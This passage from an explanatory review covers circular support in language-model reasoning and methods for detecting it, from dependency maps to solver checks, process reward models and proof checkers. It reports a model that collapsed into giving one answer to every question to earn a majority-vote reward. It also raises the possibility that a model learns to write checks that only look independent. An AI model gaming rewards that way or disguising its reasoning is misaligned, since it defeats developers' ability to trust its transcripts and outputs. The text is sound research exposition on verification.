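This can work without any new information. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 44%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60%. It has become more consistent, but it now gets the other 40 questions wrong every time.

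In this example, accuracy can't exceed that of the original majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found that real models could exceed that limit, perhaps because what a model learns from one question helps it with others, and because its majority answers improve during training.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that such gains may not last. Majority-vote rewards at first worked about as well as rewards based on the correct answers, but with longer training, performance could suddenly collapse. The model had learned to give the same answer to different questions. If every attempt produces the answer "1", every attempt matches the majority and earns the full reward. At that point the reward was no longer evidence that an answer was right, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn it (a likelihood ratio of 1).

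The researchers delayed or avoided the collapse by stopping training early, by using fixed labels from an earlier version of the model, or by training on easier questions. The fixed labels can still be wrong, but the model can't change them by changing its answers.

Another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, found that even random rewards substantially improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, but did little for Llama and OLMo models. Training may have mostly brought out abilities the Qwen models already had. An improvement after training on a model's own verdicts therefore doesn't prove that the verdicts were accurate.

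Developers can't detect a collapse from the reward either, because the reward is highest when all the answers agree. To notice that accuracy has fallen, they need some questions with independently known answers. Experts who graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs provided a similar outside check.

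## How can circular support be detected?

There are four main ways to look for circular support: mapping which lines of a solution depend on which others, changing a premise and repeating the check, training a model to detect the fault, and translating the argument into a form a proof checker can verify. The first two test for it most directly. Researchers have mostly trained and tested detectors on a different fault. A proof checker can rule out circular proofs, but it can't check whether the translation is faithful to the original argument.

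### Mapping which lines rest on which

The graph definition of circularity can be turned into a procedure for detecting circular support. A checker first links each line of the solution to the statements it needs. It then marks every line that follows from the question or from lines already marked, and repeats this step until a round adds no new marks. If a line the solution asserts is still unmarked, it lacks independent support.

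Suppose a model writes seven lines about the tank:

| | Line | What it needs | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first pipe moves 240 / 6 = 40 litres an hour. | The question | Yes |
| 2 | The second pipe moves 240 / 8 = 30 litres an hour. | The question | Yes |
| 3 | Both pipes add water. | Line 7 | No |
| 4 | So the tank gains 70 litres an hour. | Lines 1, 2 and 3 | No |
| 5 | It fills in 240 / 70 = 3.43 hours. | The question and line 4 | No |
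| 6 | Check: in 3.43 hours at that rate, the tank receives 240 litres. | Lines 4 and 5 | No |
| 7 | That fills it exactly, so both pipes must be adding water. | The question and line 6 | No |

The first round marks lines 1 and 2, and the second marks no others. Line 4 depends on line 3, line 3 on line 7, line 7 on line 6, and line 6 on line 4. Lines 3 to 7 therefore have no independent support, although every calculation in them is correct.

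If the model had stopped line 7 at "That fills it exactly", line 3 would have no support. The solution would then have a gap instead of a circle, but the same five lines would stay unmarked. The model could repair the solution by replacing line 3 with "The second pipe is a drain, so it removes water", which follows from the question. The rate then becomes 10 litres an hour, the answer becomes 24 hours, and every line of the corrected solution gets a mark.

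Whoever does the marking has to test each inference as well as record its links, because a line can cite the question without following from it. For example, a model could write, "The question says both pipes are open, so both add water." Wording can also mislead. The bare calculation "70 × 3.43 = 240" deserves a mark because it is true whatever the pipes do, but it doesn't support line 7 unless the tank gains 70 litres an hour.

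### Where the marking rule comes from

Programs have kept this kind of record since the 1970s. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, described a component of problem-solving software that stores the reasons for each of the program's beliefs. A belief can have several justifications, but the system accepts it only if they provide "well-founded support", Doyle's term for a non-circular proof from the program's basic hypotheses. When a new justification is added, the system checks whether it supports a previously unsupported belief, then follows the links to see which other beliefs it can now accept.

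Doyle's system could also accept one statement because it had no proof of another. For example, it might assume that the second pipe adds water unless something shows that the pipe is a drain. If the program later proves that it is a drain, the assumption loses its support, and so do the rate of 70, the answer of 3.43 hours and the check. A language model has no such record, so it can write that the second pipe is a drain and keep using 70, as in the "fake corrections" that Jiang and colleagues observed.

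Researchers in logic programming, where a program consists of facts and rules, ran into the same problem. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* discusses a program with one fact and one rule. The fact could be that Ann is married to Bob, and the rule that if X is married to Y, then Y is married to X. It follows that Bob is married to Ann. Now suppose someone adds that Bob is married to Bob. The rule seems to support this too, because when X and Y are both Bob, the rule becomes "if Bob is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Bob."

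So it isn't enough for each belief to be supported by a rule. One solution that Lifschitz describes is to require an order in which each belief rests only on earlier ones. "Ann is married to Bob" can come first and "Bob is married to Ann" second. "Bob is married to Bob" can't appear in the order, because it would have to come before itself. The two statements about Ann and Bob also support each other, but that loop is harmless because one of them is given as a fact.

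*Unfounded Sets and Well-Founded Semantics for General Logic Programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1988) introduced the term "unfounded set" for the faulty case. Roughly, a set of statements is unfounded if every usable rule that could support one of them needs a member of the set. Lines 3 to 7 of the tank solution form an unfounded set. Beck (2017) describes a partial correspondence between Doyle's kind of system and answer set programming, a form of logic programming that builds on these ideas.

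### Getting a model to draw the map

Doyle's program recorded its own justifications, but a language model's solution is ordinary text, so the links between its steps have to be inferred. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, used language models to find these links. For each step of a solution, a model lists the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a search through the links finds "accumulation errors", steps that are valid in themselves but depend on an incorrect earlier step. In the tank solution, the division in line 5 is an accumulation error.

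The larger models were good at finding premises. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of them and GPT-4o found 90 to 94%, depending on the set of problems. But 14 to 31% of the steps that GPT-4o listed weren't premises. Mukherjee and colleagues consider extra premises harmless, since a step with too many premises can still be verified. Extra premises can cause errors in marking, though, because a false link to an unsupported line would leave a sound line unmarked.

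Models found errors more accurately when they saw only a step's premises instead of the whole solution. On solutions to school problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. The improvement was largest for accumulation errors. In solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors when it saw the whole solution and 45% when it used its own map of the premises. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 12% to 58%, but its recognition of correct steps fell from 97% to 89%. All these figures use labels from another model, o1-preview, as the standard. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of its premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

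This kind of map can't show a circle, because a step's premises have to come from earlier in the solution. More recent projects have the same restriction. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) all tell the model that draws the map to choose a step's premises only from earlier steps, never the step itself.

The restriction makes sense for finding ordinary errors, but it hides the fault in the tank solution. The only reason for line 3 comes four lines later, so line 3 would get an empty list of premises. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, an empty list means a step needs no earlier step, as when it copies a fact from a document. If software took the empty list to mean that line 3 came from the question, it would mark line 3 and then lines 4 to 7.

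You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, came closer to the marking procedure. Their method, ARES, goes through a solution in order and has a language model estimate how likely each claim is to follow from the claims accepted so far. It accepts the claim with that probability, moves on to the next one, and repeats the whole process many times. A claim's score is its average probability over all the runs:

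τₖ = average over runs of P(claim k follows from the claims accepted in that run)

Suppose the language model gives line 3 of the tank solution a 10% chance of following from the question. In one run out of ten, ARES accepts line 3, and lines 4 to 7 then follow. In the other nine, it rejects line 3, which leaves the later lines unsupported. All five lines therefore score about 0.1. A judge that reads the whole solution at once might give line 5 full marks because the division is right.

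To test this, You and colleagues made artificial chains of deductions and removed one of the rules they needed. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, ARES scored 0.90 out of 1 at separating sound steps from unsound ones, compared with 0.63 for a judge that read the whole chain. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 0.89 or above, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions, ARES and the judge both scored 0.64. You and colleagues suggest that errors spread less in such solutions, and that the people who label them don't always mark the steps an error has spread to.

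The "guarantees" in the title cover only sampling error. For a solution with ten steps, 265 runs are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its true average with 90% probability. But if the language model wrongly rates "both pipes add water" as following from the question, more runs will make the score more precise without correcting it.

### Using logic to check each link

A solver, a program that checks whether one logical formula follows from others, can make those judgments more reliably than a language model. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate each step of a solution into logic. The solver then tested whether the step followed from the statements established so far. If it didn't, the model looked for extra premises in the question, supporting documents, or common sense. A solution passed if such premises were enough to prove every step.

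The table shows how well a pass predicted a right answer. The last column is the likelihood ratio that these figures imply.

| Questions | Right answers overall | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 5.1 |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 1.7 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 1.2 |

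Passing the check was strong evidence that a solution was correct for the logic puzzles, where the question contains everything needed and translates easily. For the biomedical questions, a pass was hardly better than no check, and most solutions failed.

VeriCoT can also miss circular support, because the premise that the model supplies for a step may be identical to the step. In one example, a step says when a boy called Charlie was born, and the model supplies the same statement as a premise. This does no harm there, because the question gives Charlie's birth year. But the model could also support line 3 of the tank solution with the premise "both pipes add water", and the solver would confirm that the line follows, since the premise and the line are the same. The solver might not find a contradiction either. VeriCoT begins with no established statements and adds them as the steps need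 them, so it might never add the fact that the second pipe is a drain. As a safeguard, Feng and colleagues include an optional LLM judge that decides whether each premise comes from its source.

In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of safeguard a standard part of the procedure. Their software checks each step as the model writes it and makes the model rewrite any step that scores too low. Part of the score depends on whether the premises come from the facts given in the question rather than from the claim the model has to prove or disprove. This directly penalises assuming the answer, although a model still judges which background assumptions are acceptable.

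The method raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.5%. On tax-law questions, its accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2%, and the share of steps that the solver couldn't verify fell from 32.6% to 10.8%. That fall is partly a result of the software selecting steps that pass the solver, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence that the method works. Despite this selection, Gemini 2.5's share of unverified steps rose on three of the eight benchmarks, including the tax-law questions, where it went from 55% to 68%.

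Hu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately on the tax-law questions. Checking only where the premises came from raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.7 percentage points. Using only the solver raised it by 12.9 points, the same as using both. Since each part alone did about as well as the two together, some of the gain may come from making the model try again.

A solution may not support its answer even if it has many verified steps. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) traces the links backward from the answer to find every step it depends on, and gives an example of a step that passes every check but isn't among them. In the tank problem, a model might correctly work out that the inlet alone would take 6 hours, then never use that result. The step would be marked as correct, but the answer of 3.43 hours would not depend on it.

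### Hiding the answer or changing a premise

A tester can find out what a check relies on by changing something and seeing whether the result changes, instead of reading the check. For a check on the tank, the obvious thing to change is the answer. If the tester replaces 3.43 hours with 5, Check A gives 350 litres and fails, so it seems to be a real test of the answer.

The trouble is that the answer and Check A share a premise, the rate of 70 litres an hour, and the tester hasn't touched it. A better test changes the rate, recalculates the answer from the new rate, and then repeats the check:

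| Change | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| None (70 litres an hour, 3.43 hours) | 240 litres, passes | 34 litres, fails |
| Only the answer, to 5 hours | 350 litres, fails | 50 litres, fails |
| The rate to 50, so the answer becomes 4.8 hours | 240 litres, passes | 48 litres, fails |
| The rate to 10, so the answer becomes 24 hours | 240 litres, passes | 240 litres, passes |

Check A passes whenever the tester carries the change through, so it provides no evidence about the rate. Check B passes only with the correct rate. The tester can discover that Check A is insensitive to the rate without knowing the right answer, which makes the method useful where there is no ground truth. However, the tester must know which premise the answer and the check share, and a map of the solution can help identify it.

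In a simpler version of the same test, the tester hides the answer and its working, then asks the model to carry out the check from the question alone. For Check A, the model would have to work out a new rate. Hiding the draft helped in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiments.

Hiding doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake again, as Jin and colleagues' models often did with medical images. To expose a stable misreading of the tank problem, the tester could change the question instead. If the drain takes 12 hours to empty the tank instead of 8, the correct filling time falls from 24 hours to 12, but the answer from a model that reads the drain as a second inlet will rise from 3.43 hours to 4. The tester can spot this error without knowing the correct time, because a slower drain can't make a tank fill more slowly.

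Ordinary checkers often fail a test of this kind on the artificial chains built by You and colleagues. In one chain, the solution derives a fact from a rule that the researchers had removed, then applies a valid rule to that fact. The judge that read the whole chain was right to reject the first step, but it gave the second full marks even though that step relied on the unsupported fact. ARES rejected both steps.

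Tests with planted changes can still make a check look better than it is. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and carry them through the later steps. When GPT-4o classified the steps of school-problem solutions in full context, it was right 75% of the time on these altered solutions but only 54% on solutions whose errors had arisen naturally. A model may reject a changed premise because the surrounding text looks odd, but accept a mistake it would make itself. This isn't a concern for a sum like Check A, because anyone can do the arithmetic. When the check is a model's opinion, a tester should try many changes and include some of the model's real mistakes.

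### Training a detector

A trained detector would need much less compute than repeated experiments on every check. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether process reward models can serve as such a detector. It contains 6,216 mathematical solutions with a label on every step. GPT-4o produced most of them by adding a fault to a correct solution. Volunteers reviewed a tenth of the items and found at least 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

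One of the nine categories, "non-circular logic", contains 758 items. The scores combine performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing scores about 50 on the whole benchmark.

| Grader | Score for non-circular logic |
|---|---|
| Humans | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 63.8 |
| o1-mini (subset) | 63.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, the best open process reward model | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (subset) | 62.7 |
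| GPT-4o | 62.4 |
| Open process reward models, average | 52.9 |

The average process reward model was barely better than chance. Some of these models approve almost everything. Across the whole benchmark, ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of right steps and 78.8% of wrong ones, so it was only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a right step as a wrong one. The figures for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are less certain because Song and colleagues tested those models on 394 items from the whole benchmark, about 48 of which would be in this category. All the models in the table are now old, and current ones may do far better.

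Better scores on PRMBench would not be enough to show that circular support can be detected, though, because Song and colleagues define circular logic as a form of redundancy. In their definition, the reasoning eventually loops back to an earlier step. Running Check B a second time would therefore be a fault, even though its premises come from the question. A solution that assumes both pipes add water and never revisits this might not count as circular, even if its only justification for the assumption depends on the answer.

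*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) uses a similar definition to make test material. It tells a model to take a number from a solution, perform operations that lead back to it, and present this as confirmation. For example, if X is 5, the model might double it to get 10, halve that, and conclude that X is indeed 5. This has the structure of Check A. But the instructions require every inserted passage to be true and unnecessary, so a detector could succeed by flagging unnecessary steps, without ever having to recognise a circular check that makes a wrong answer look right.

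Other recent detectors also look for faults related to circular support. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) trained process reward models on about a million steps from planning problems, such as rearranging blocks. A planning program supplied the labels, so they didn't depend on a language model's judgment. A move gets half credit if the best plan must then return to an earlier position. The lower score reflects wasted effort and doesn't measure whether one statement supports another. *LCoT-GV* (2026) trains a verifier on graphs of which steps entail or contradict each other. These graphs are closer to a map of support, but the verifier learns to predict whether each step is correct, not whether its support is circular. The CUSUM alarms that Duan and colleagues used detect repetition, which can occur without circular support.

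A fairer test would use pairs of solutions that differ only in where a premise gets its support. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) uses similar pairs, built from 144 sets of statements in which the truth of each statement depends on all the others, as when Ann says that Bob is telling the truth and Bob says the same about Ann. Each set has a "grounded twin", which replaces the references that close the loop with fixed values. If a model treats the two versions differently, the wording is unlikely to be the main reason. In the tank example, one solution could take its rate from the question and its twin could take the same rate from an earlier guess. A detector of circular support would have to tell them apart, even when both reach the right answer.

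### Using a proof checker

Proof checkers avoid the problem by rejecting circular proofs. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, every step has to follow from axioms, definitions, stated assumptions or theorems that Lean has already checked. A proof can use the theorem it is proving only for smaller cases, and Lean has to confirm that the cases can't keep shrinking forever. It would therefore accept the proof that every whole number is even or odd, but not the argument that every whole number is at most 100.

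Proof checkers are especially valuable for proofs too long for anyone to hold in mind. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, is spread over hundreds of articles, and mathematicians closed one serious gap in it only in 2004. In a proof of that length, one author could rely on a result whose own proof depends on what the author is trying to show, and few readers would be able to tell. A proof checker would reject the circular argument. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier used a proof checker called Coq to complete a proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important part of the classification.

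But a proof checker can only verify the statement it receives. Someone could ask Lean to prove that a 240-litre tank gaining 70 litres an hour fills in 24/7 hours, or about 3.43. The theorem is true and Lean would accept it. The mistake about the drain is now one of the theorem's assumptions, which the checker doesn't test. An accurate translation would state that one pipe adds 40 litres an hour and the other removes 30, and nobody could prove the answer of 3.43 hours from that.

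The assumptions can also fail by contradicting each other, in which case they imply every conclusion, including the one the author wants. Hu and colleagues guard against this by having the solver confirm that all the premises of a step can be true together. An author can also add the desired conclusion to Lean as a new axiom. Anyone who checks can easily discover this, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.

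Translation is therefore the weak point, and language models now do much of it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can prove that the translated steps follow from the premises, but can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct. If the model that misread the drain also writes the formal statement, it may repeat its mistake there, and it could do so again when asked to compare the two versions. A person has to decide whether the formal statement means what the question meant. For a long proof, this still takes much less work than checking every step, because that person can read the final theorem and its definitions instead of thousands of pages of argument.

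### What a transcript leaves out

Mapping a solution and running a detector on it both depend on what the model wrote, which may leave out something the model relied on. *Would this change your answer?* reports such omissions in a reasoning model. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect some inconsistencies only by comparing a model's answers to two related questions.

Training against circular checks could make this problem worse. If developers penalised checks that look circular, a model might learn to write checks that look independent while still settling on its answer beforehand. A map of its solutions would then show more marked lines, and a detector would flag fewer checks. A test that changes a premise is harder to fool because it measures whether the verdict changes, rather than how the model explains it.

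How much this matters depends on what people want from the transcript. Someone who only wants to know how long the tank takes to fill can do the sums in Check B and accept or reject the answer, regardless of why the model wrote the check. A developer who wants to know whether the model will catch its next mistake needs to know whether its checks affect its answers, and the transcript may not show that.
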